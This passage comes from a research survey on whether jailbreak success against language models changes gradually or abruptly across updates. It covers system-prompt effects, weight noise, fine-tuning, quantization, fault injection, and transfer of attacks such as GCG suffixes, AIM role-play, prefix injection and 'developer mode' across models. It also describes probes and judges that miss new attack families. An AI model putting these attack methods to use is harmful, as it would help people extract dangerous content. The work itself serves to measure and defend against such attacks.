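The rules of Go still guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and a perfect player would still win at least half its games against every one of these adversaries, but KataGo's training did not converge to perfect play. The proofs assume an idealised form of self-play that finds the best response to earlier play at every step, whereas KataGo improves an approximate network, mostly on positions from its own games. If both copies misjudge rings, neither tries to exploit the mistake, and the games contain little evidence of it. The program's results against itself can't reveal the problem either, because it wins half of those games however exploitable it is.

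Results on small boards support this explanation. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that the program can list most of the best opening lines. The adversaries won some games on 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, but without rings or gifts. Tseng and colleagues attribute these wins to extra points that favoured Black. As board size increased, the gift attack and the ninth adversary's rings first appeared at 11 by 11, and the separate adversary's rings at 15 by 15. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the adversaries played more than half of their training games on the full board and few on the smallest ones.

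Other training methods may get closer to equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suggest keeping a population of different opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium in the board game Stratego. Stratego's tree of possible moves is 10^175 times larger than Go's.

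## Controlled experiments that make small changes to a model

The KataGo networks in the Go experiments were months of training apart, so an attack's win rate could have changed suddenly or gradually between them. To find out which, researchers have to make a small change to a model in many stages and test the same attacks at each stage.

### Jumps and steep slopes

A neural network's output probabilities change continuously with its weights. Suppose a chatbot samples each token in proportion to these probabilities, and a judge marks each possible reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The success rate of a fixed prompt is then

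success rate = sum over all replies of (probability of the reply) × (judge's mark)

If replies have a maximum length, a prompt's success rate is a finite sum of continuous functions, so it is continuous too. The success rate of the best prompt in a family is also continuous, by the earlier argument about finite lists of attacks, so no success rate can jump in this idealised case.

Many tests set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero, so the chatbot always picks the most likely next token. If two first tokens are nearly tied, one starting a refusal and the other an answer, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change the prompt's success rate from 0 to 1. Image classifiers can change just as abruptly, because they output the most likely label. Scoring success as yes or no adds another threshold. As replies become gradually more specific,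 the score can stay at 0 until one is specific enough for the judge to count as a success.

A steep but continuous change in an attack's success rate can harm a developer as much as a sudden jump. The earlier bound on how exploitable an old equilibrium becomes after an update is twice the largest change in any success rate, whether or not that change is continuous. Unlike with a jump, a developer can make a steep change safer by updating in smaller steps.

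Two measurements can't tell the two apart. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time before an update and 60% after it, the rate may have jumped, or it may have risen steadily all the way. A better test blends the old and new weights:

blended weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

The developer measures each attack family's success rate at many values of α between 0 and 1, then adds more points where a rate changes fastest. The difference between neighbouring points shrinks towards zero as they get closer together, unless the rate jumps between them. If two smooth curves cross, the best attack changes even though neither success rate jumps.

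The test needs the same judge and the same large set of requests at every point. With only 50 requests, a measured attack success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Each attack also needs to be run both with the old prompts and with a fresh search at each point. The old prompts show only whether they still work, so the fresh search is needed to show how well that family of attacks can do. The two models must have the same architecture, and nobody trained the models that lie on the straight line between them.

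### One model under different system prompts

The largest shifts come from an experiment that left the weights unchanged and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. The attacks were PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA. LAA uses the model's next-token probabilities to search for an effective ending to the prompt.

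They made each attack prompt against the model in its default state. They then sent the same prompts to the model under five other system prompts, each describing a personality. The temperature was zero. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Without an attack, none of the requests succeeded in any state. The success rates for two of the models were:

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
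|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR | 4% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |

Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised the LAA attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, and telling Llama-3.1-8B to be agreeable cut the AutoDAN attack's from 54% to 2%. No personality was safer in every case. The conscientious prompt that helped LAA against Llama-2-7B made no difference to AutoDAN.

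In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default, but the effect is less uniform than this count makes it look. In nine of the 18, the largest increase was 2 or 4 percentage points (one or two requests out of 50), and the highest of five results will often exceed a single result by chance.

The best attack also changed on Llama-2-7B, from AutoDAN against the default version to LAA against the conscientious and neurotic versions. The order changed because LAA's success rate rose sharply while AutoDAN's barely moved. It is impossible to say whether LAA's rate rose abruptly or gradually, since there is no obvious halfway point between two system prompts. On the other six models, LAA was the best or joint best attack in every state.

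The change closest to a small step was rewording the prompts. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them with LAA on Llama-2-13B. The average rates ranked the five personalities in the same order as the original wordings did, from 46.8% for open down to 18.4% for agreeable. But all five averages were higher than the original rates, which for the agreeable prompt was only 6%.

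They also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a tutor or a data analyst. On Llama-2-13B, the LAA attack succeeded 14% of the time by default. The role prompts' effects ranged from lowering that rate by 10 points (performance engineer) to raising it by 50 points (philosophy tutor). On Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised the rate from its default of 2% to between 10% and 86%, so a developer who tested only the default would have underestimated the attack's success under every role prompt.

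These are small open models, and the results depend on the zero temperature. When Park and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, LAA's default success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 20%, and the gaps between states narrowed for LAA but widened for AutoDAN. The results depend even more on the choice of requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientious prompt raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 53.9%, but on two other sets of requests LAA never worked on that model in any state.

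The prompts were also mostly not adapted to each personality. When LAA could tune them, no rate changed by more than 12 points, and about 80% of the tuned endings were identical to the originals. A search that adapted its prompts more might have found smaller differences between the states, or might have raised the worst case further.

### The refusal direction

A network represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Park and colleagues built on a 2024 finding that a chatbot's refusals depend largely on one direction in the space of these activations. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-13B just before it began its reply, and used it to find a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. Given one successful and one failed attack, the classifier correctly identified the successful one about 97% of the time. A state's average position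 along the direction also correlated with its attack success rate, with a coefficient of 0.94. For the role prompts, which were not used to train the classifier, the figures were 89% and 0.61.

This predicts which attacks work but doesn't show that the direction causes them to work. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by pushing its activations along the average difference between harmful and harmless replies. The harmful requests already carried some random noise. As the push went from strongly towards harmless to strongly towards harmful in four equal steps, the success rate roughly doubled at each step, from 1.9% to 3.3%, 6.1%, 12.7% and 25.1%. Pushes of the same size in a random direction left the rate between 6.1% and 8.9%.

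These five points, each based on 7,680 replies at temperature 1, form a smooth curve. A stricter judge gave much lower rates, but they also rose along the direction. Perhaps system prompts move a model a long way along a curve like this one, which would make the shift from 2% to 58% large but not abrupt. That is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and found their directions in different ways.

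### Random noise in the weights

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the blending test. The researchers moved the weights of four open chatbots in random directions and measured safety at about 20 points along each line. To measure it, they sent 80 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Each model stayed about as safe as the original until its weights had moved some distance, and then the attack success rate rose like a step function. They call the region within that distance the safety basin. Scores on general-knowledge tests changed more gradually.

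The lines extended to half the size of the original weights in each direction, so neighbouring points were about 5% of the original weights' size apart. The edge of the basin could be a jump or a slope that fits between two points. Decoding without randomness would also have made the edge look sharper.

The far ends of the lines are poor evidence about safety. When Peng and colleagues shifted Llama-2-7B's weights by a quarter of their size in one direction, the model answered a harmful request fluently, but it still refused after an equal shift in the opposite direction. At half the weights' size, it produced gibberish in both directions, which the phrase test counts as a successful attack. The basin also appeared when a safety classifier judged the replies. *AsFT* (2025), which presents a later method for safer fine-tuning, defines a basin as a region where the attack success rate stays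 below a chosen threshold. A region can meet this definition whether the rate rises gradually or abruptly at its edge.

A newer model also tolerates random noise. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when every weight received Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper uses this average to bound how far fine-tuning can reduce safety, by the same reasoning as for smoothed image classifiers.

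But such a bound covers only very small updates. The calculation for smoothed classifiers shows that an average of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.5 only for updates that move the weights a total distance of up to about 0.004 (1.28 × 0.003). The noise moves the model's 7.6 billion weights a total distance of about 260. A model can therefore withstand nearly every random change of that length and still fail after a much shorter change in a deliberately chosen direction.

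*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) found that attackers able to tamper with the stored weights could make three small chatbots comply with harmful requests more than 80% of the time by making at most 25 chosen changes.

Noise has the opposite effect on ready-made jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues found that slightly perturbing the weights often stopped prompts that worked on the original model. They had only six jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B, four of which worked before perturbation, but the pattern was the same on Vicuna. A developer could perturb the weights before each reply as a defence, though Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by tuning prompts against many perturbed copies at once. A fall in the success of old prompts after an update may therefore be only weak evidence of how well the same family of attacks would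 do after a fresh search.

### Fine-tuning and compression

The training data determine the direction in which fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 harmful examples, and the share of 520 plain harmful requests that it answered rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 harmful examples, the share rose to 95.4%, but when they mixed in 100 safe examples, it stayed at 0.2%. They also found that the model moved further from the original with each of five passes through the 100 harmful examples, until it left the basin.

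Most of the damage happened somewhere between zero and ten examples. Five saved models per run are too few to show whether refusals declined gradually or all at once. The comparison with mixed data is more useful to a developer because it shows that what the data contains can matter more than the amount of training.

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared two small Qwen3 models at 16 bits with compressed versions. Another language model judged how often they complied with unsafe requests:

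| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14.7% | 56.7% |
| 8 bits | 13.3% | 59.8% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 bits | 19.0% | 77.6% |

AWQ is a more careful method that usually also stores weights in 4 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the result. For the larger model, the rise at 4 bits amounts to 13 more requests out of 300, which could be chance. That model's compliance with requests to deceive rose more clearly, from 42.7% to 53.7%. The smaller model's rise was large, but much of it may reflect a general breakdown rather than a loss of safety. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its 4-bit replies as incoherent because they kept repeating themselves, compared with 3% at 16 bits, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

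*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed chatbots, says they are far more susceptible to jailbreaks because rounding errors blur the fine distinctions on which refusals depend. The Qwen3 results support this at most for the crudest compression.

An attack can also affect the full-precision and compressed versions of a model differently. Agnihotri and colleagues found a piece of text that made full-precision Qwen3-4B slightly more cautious and its 4-bit version slightly more compliant. The gap between them on unseen requests grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points. In the fault-injection study, jailbreaks made by altering the full-precision weights kept almost all their effect after 8-bit compression but lost much of it at 4 bits. Tests on the full-precision model are therefore a fair guide to how a lightly compressed copy will behave, but a poor one if the compression is heavy.

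### Catastrophic overfitting

The best-documented collapse occurs in image classifiers. Adversarial training usually searches for the worst change to each picture in many small steps, which is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one large step can be enough if it starts from a random point. In six minutes, they trained a classifier that got 45% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under a strong multi-step attack.

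The method failed completely when the training attack's step size was slightly larger. With a step of 10/255 of the brightness range, accuracy under the strong attack was 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, it was 0%, although accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 83.8% to 86.1%. Every step size above 11/255 gave 0%. In the failed runs, robustness first developed normally, then vanished within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), though the classifier still resisted the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

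*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) later found the same collapse with a different single-step attack. *SORA* (2026) also describes robustness to stronger attacks falling to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to the weak attack rises rapidly. By contrast, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that ordinary overfitting in adversarial training reduces robustness gradually.

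Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested whether the collapse is a jump by measuring at finer intervals. When measured once per epoch, accuracy under the strong attack fell from 45% to 0.5% between one measurement and the next. When Pan repeated the training and saved the model every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches. An early sign appeared 200 to 300 batches before the fall, when the training attack began to push pictures in a different direction from the strong attack.

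The pictures also became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of those that had withstood the strong attack failed at least 100 batches before the median picture. The first to fail tended to be those that the healthy classifier had classified correctly by the smallest margin. The average result over 1,000 pictures therefore declines over a stretch of training, even though each picture's result changes abruptly.

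Pan also ran a version of the blending test, moving from a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, to the current weights. For pairs taken after the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77% along the path, most steeply after 60 to 80% of the distance. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so the training process seems to get almost no signal of this drop in robustness.

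That explains why training doesn't correct the problem. The training attack is no longer anything like a best response, and a developer who watches only its success rate will think the defence is improving. The strong attack doesn't belong to a newly found family, since it was always within the permitted distance. Even a stronger check can mislead. After the collapse, one model had 86% robust accuracy against a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack defeated it.

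Researchers disagree about the cause. Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger. The work on cross-class features finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. These accounts may describe the same event at different levels.

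The collapse can be avoided. Wong and colleagues reached 40.4% robust accuracy in the run with 16 brightness steps by stopping training when a five-step attack suddenly started to succeed. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. In one improved training method, half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset and none did with it. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in the original single-step method, where the running average eventually drifts too.

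A developer who slightly changes a training setting, such as step size, and retrains can end up with very different weights, because each update affects all the later ones. The attack's success rate can therefore change a lot even if it has no jumps as a function of the weights.

### Success against the number of attempts

Attack success can look much smoother when the attacker's effort varies and the model stays fixed. Biroli studied attackers who keep sending randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one works. With q for the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds, the earlier formula for repeated attempts becomes

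success after N attempts = 1 − average over requests of (1 − q)^N

The average matters because some requests are much harder than others. If q is 50% for one request and 0.1% for another, the average chance of at least one success per request is about 50% after ten attempts on each and about 82% after a thousand.

Biroli's model assumes that the chance of a harmful reply to one altered copy is

p = exp(−α − η/T)

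or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here α is the request's own resistance, η is an extra barrier that depends on the random alteration, and T is the temperature. Five numbers then describe a chatbot. They are the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a second quantity that governs how large η tends to be, and the correlation between the two.

For two Qwen2.5 chatbots, Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 alterations per request and used them to predict the results of up to 10,000. The predicted share of requests still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for a rival formula. Earlier studies had reported a power law, under which each doubling of the attempts cuts the unbroken share by the same proportion. In these data, each doubling cut the share by a larger proportion than the last, so extrapolating a power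 law would overestimate how many attempts a chatbot can withstand.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies as harmful, and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. When Biroli checked 500 replies by hand, only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. The predictions remained accurate with the second, stricter judge.

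A smooth curve of attack success against the number of attempts, N, is not evidence that success changes smoothly with the model. If attempts are independent, each further attempt adds no more to the success rate than the one before, whatever the values of q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The curve can therefore never suddenly steepen, but an update to the model can still change q abruptly. If an update raised q from 0.1% to 5% for every request, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time instead of 2%, and both versions would have smooth curves. A developer therefore has to measure the curve again for each new version.

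The success rate per attempt can also be sensitive to the kind of attempt. On Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the size of the random noise by about 30% raised the median request's success rate from 0% to 18%. On Qwen2.5-3B, moving up one noise level never raised it by more than 3 percentage points.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers that learn from their failures, such as PAIR. Their success rate can stall and then rise quickly, as it did for the first cyclic adversary in Go.

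## Experiments on whether attacks transfer between models

Blending two models' weights works only if they have the same architecture, and a new generation of a model often has a different one. Researchers can still develop attacks against one model and run them on another. If the old attacks transfer (also work on the new model), attackers' best response has changed gradually or not at all. Otherwise, attackers have to find other attacks.

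A successful transfer is easier to interpret than a failed one, because a reused attack gives only a lower bound on the new model's worst-case success rate. An attacker who reuses an old attack has moved first, in the sense of a Stackelberg game, and can't do better than one who tunes the attack to the new model. If an old attack succeeds 55% of the time on a new model, the worst-case rate is at least 55%. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the worst-case rate could be anything from 5% upwards, which is why the blending test also required a fresh search.

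### Suffixes that worked on many models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG and its gibberish suffixes, and reported "a notable degree of transfer" to models whose weights the attacker can't see. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that suffixes optimised on open models jailbroke ChatGPT and Claude. Chatbots from rival companies seemed to share a weakness.

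Later work found the transfer unreliable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, called it "highly inconsistent, unpredictable, and sometimes, elusive", especially against models with heavy safety training. They cite Meade and colleagues' *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). In a February talk, Angell (2026) said that gibberish suffixes no longer work well on most models. A new search can still find suffixes that work, as Paulus and colleagues' GCG results on small open models show.

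Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined when a suffix transfers. For each of four small open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the suffixes on the other requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was a jailbreak, and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for but succeeded on others.

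Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. Once the statistical model also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes, it explained between 61% and 79%. The better predictors were how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction and how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction. Both quantities change continuously with a model's weights. If they determine whether an attack works, a small update should change the outcome only for requests that were already close to the threshold between refusal and compliance, so the average success rate over many requests would change gradually.

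Transfer also depended on direction. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes made for Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. The similarity of the two models can't explain this difference, since similarity is the same in both directions.

### Jailbreak strength and model similarity

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) measures how far similarity does explain transfer. Its final version covers 33 kinds of jailbreak and 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Applying each jailbreak to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts, and each model replied to every prompt ten times. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength against a model is its average score over the ten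 replies, and its success is the highest of the ten scores.

Their measure of similarity uses no harmful prompts. Angell and colleagues fed 10,000 ordinary instructions to each model and recorded its activations four fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest. The similarity of two models is then

(neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists) / (neighbour pairs that appear in either model's lists)

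It is 1 if the two models group the instructions identically, and it doesn't depend on how many dimensions each model uses.

They measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the second model is stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores for the two directions. No pair of very similar models had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Angell described the overall relationship between similarity and transfer as a loose correlation. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

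This score compares rankings, so it can stay high when success rates fall. Suppose an update blocks all but the strongest tenth of the prompts that used to work. A prompt's strength on the old model would still predict almost perfectly whether it works on the new one. A high score is therefore evidence against a change in which attack works best, but not against an abrupt change in the success rate.

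A correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, so the researchers tried to increase similarity by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student trained on the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of its own refusals, which were included because fine-tuning on harmless data alone tends to destroy a model's safeguards. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In the largest of three pairs, with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

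Prompts that were strong against the student then did better against the teacher, in all three pairs and at every threshold of strength. Part of this gain may come from selection. The teacher didn't change, so each stock prompt worked on it exactly as well as before. The average could rise only because different prompts now beat the student, for example because the student had learned to refuse prompts that the teacher also refuses.

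In a second, more convincing test, Angell and colleagues ran GCG anew against each student before and after distillation. The suffixes made after distillation transferred better to the teacher than those made before. Transfer improved slightly for the 3-billion-parameter student, by nearly half for the 7-billion one, and by even more for the 14-billion one.

Even so, distillation changes other things besides similarity. A listener at the talk asked whether one distilled student's extra safety came from its teacher or only from additional fine-tuning, and Angell said the evidence couldn't separate the two. The wording of the main claim has also softened. The 2025 version says that similarity "causally improves" transfer, whereas the abstract of the final version says that increasing similarity "systematically increases" transfer.

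The final version also reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which cast the model in a role, transfer far more often than cipher-based ones, which disguise the text. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models. Some ciphers may transfer poorly for a simpler reason. Angell pointed out that when an attack strips the vowels from a request, a model may misunderstand it and give a harmless answer to a different question. Such an attack would transfer only between models that can read the cipher, even if other models had the same gap in their safety training.

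Persona attacks don't work equally well on all models either. AIM, one of the most successful jailbreaks in the collection, asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. It was very strong on only three to six of the 20 models. It was one of the strongest attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, until the researchers distilled Llama-3.1-8B into that model. Qwen2.5-7B then began to refuse, even though the distillation used no jailbreaks.

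### Predicting success from activations

If jailbreaks shared a mechanism, a detector trained on some methods should also recognise when other methods succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will work. A separate grading model labelled which attempts had produced the harmful content.

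The best of the 35 methods varied from model to model:

| Model | Median success rate of the methods | Best method | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | Request for a Wikipedia article | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | Pretend developer mode | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | Prefix injection | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | AIM | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | Prefix injection | over 60% |

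Prefix injection tells the model how to begin its reply. An attacker who knew only that AIM works against Ministral would have picked the wrong method for each of the other four models. The best method also differed between the two Llama models, although they are closely related releases from the same developer.

The probes predicted success on methods they had seen in training with more than 80% accuracy for three of the models and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below chance, except on Ministral, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

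That conclusion may be too strong. Success rates differ so much between methods that a probe could do well just by identifying the method and its usual success rate. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if that method exploited the same underlying weakness. The result does show that a monitor that works well on known families of attacks can be worse than having no monitor when used on a newly found family.

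By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks can be used to make quite different classes less effective, and that successful jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. The two findings are compatible, because different jailbreaks may use different mechanisms to produce the same final effect, which is that the model fails to recognize harm. Strengthening that recognition would then hinder all of them, while a probe that had learned the mechanism of one method would miss others.

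Predictions carry over better when the attacks are of a familiar kind and only the model is new. Many chatbots are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and *One Leak Away* (2025) tests whether jailbreaks made for the original also work on the copies. Probes trained on several copies of Llama-2-7B used only the original's activations to predict whether jailbreaks would work on a copy they hadn't seen, with about 75% accuracy. Much of what an attacker knows about the original seems to remain useful after this kind of fine-tuning.

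### Attacks through images

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture until the model complies with harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested such attacks on more than 40 open models. The altered pictures rarely worked on any model except those they were made for. They transferred partially between models that started from the same weights, when one had received extra data or more training. They did not transfer when one model was trained in a single stage and the other in two.

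Gupta and colleagues explain why text can transfer when pictures don't. Let a network turn an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), its internal representation, and then compute its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute exactly the same output from a rotated representation if its weights are rotated to match. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both networks. But an attacker who adds a fixed vector δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where w is the first network's output weights and Q is the rotation. For the attack that most harms the first network, the fraction of the harm that transfers to the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

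For a random rotation, this share averages about √(2/(πH)) in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. For H = 4,096 dimensions, typical of a small chatbot, it is about 1.2%, so the attack has almost no effect on a network that behaves identically to the original on every ordinary input.

The same formula shows that an attack can fail to transfer even when the worst case is unchanged. A rotation doesn't change the length of w, so an attacker who starts again on the second network can do exactly as much harm as on the first, even though the best response is now almost at right angles to the old one. If the rotation is gradual, the best response also changes gradually. After 10 degrees the old attack keeps 98% of its effect, and after 60 degrees it keeps half.

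A component called a projector converts pictures into the kind of numbers the language model uses internally, while text enters as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Because each model has its own projector, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, treats an adversarial picture as an attack on the model's internal representation. Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks can transfer between two models if their representations are closely aligned.

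Their other experiments mostly agree with this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pictures altered to fool one classifier fooled the others nearly as often, but alterations to one classifier's internal layers seldom worked on the others. For language models, they optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that take the place of words, and these hardly ever worked on another model.

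Text attacks don't always transfer, though. Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on two vision-language models at a time and tried the resulting suffix, without an image, on 14 others. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across models, and it tended to be higher on models built on the same language model. The proof that text attacks transfer perfectly assumes two networks that give identical outputs for every input, including gibberish, but real models agree mostly on inputs that resemble their training data.

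### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers four generations of Google's open Gemma models, so of these studies it comes closest to testing a developer's own updates. It is also the only one that replays old attacks and also searches for new ones on every generation.

The search fills a grid of 288 cells, each a combination of a strategy (such as role-play), an encoding (such as Base64, or none) and a category of harm. It keeps the best attack it finds for each cell. An attack counts as successful if a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judges the reply to be both harmful and not a refusal. The success rate is the share of stored attacks that succeed. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and the averages were:

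| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stored attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Plain requests, no attack | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Replies that weren't refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Safety got worse between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, then improved. When Mitra replayed each model's stored attacks on the other three, only 1.4 to 7.9% succeeded. Of the attacks evolved against Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

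On the two newest models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks succeeded less often than plain requests. On Gemma 3, they succeeded 4.5 to 6.7% of the time, while plain requests got harmful answers 11.3% of the time. On Gemma 4, the rates were 1.4 to 2.8% and 4.6%. On Gemma 1, the rates were similar, at 4.7 to 7.9% for replayed attacks and 5.2% for plain requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different mixes of topics, but it suggests that the search had tuned its attacks so closely to one model that they gave no advantage over plain requests on the next. A developer who tested Gemma 4 only with the old attacks would have measured a success rate of about 2%, while a fresh search reached 12.3%.

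These figures come from the study's second version, published in November 2026. The first version gave much higher transfer rates, which still circulate (44 to 46% into Gemma 3, 49 to 52% into Gemma 1 and 14 to 18% into Gemma 4), because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Most of those replies weren't harmful. Mitra calculates that the old criterion overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap for translated requests, and Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges exaggerate transfer in this way.

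The new criterion also depends on a weak judge. A larger model checked 46 replies that the small one had labelled harmful and confirmed 34 of the labels. Across all 52 replies in the check, agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), although κ is often low when nearly all replies have the same label. The judge was more reliable on cybercrime (18 of 21 labels confirmed) than on misinformation (6 of 9).

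With three runs per model, no difference between two generations could reach statistical significance. The runs also varied widely. On Gemma 2, the cybercrime rates in the three runs were 11.1%, 50.0% and 80.6%. Someone who ran the search once before an update and once after could see a large change caused entirely by variation between runs. The fall from 83.3% to 1.9% between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 is too large and consistent to dismiss as variation between runs, but it concerns a topic, not an attack family. Perhaps Gemma 4 learned to recognise requests about hacking however an attacker phrases them.

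The changes between generations were also large. Gemma 4 has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma 1, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, a change that Mitra suspects may have disrupted its safety training. The four generations are too far apart for their rates to show whether anything changed abruptly.

### Shared representations or quirks

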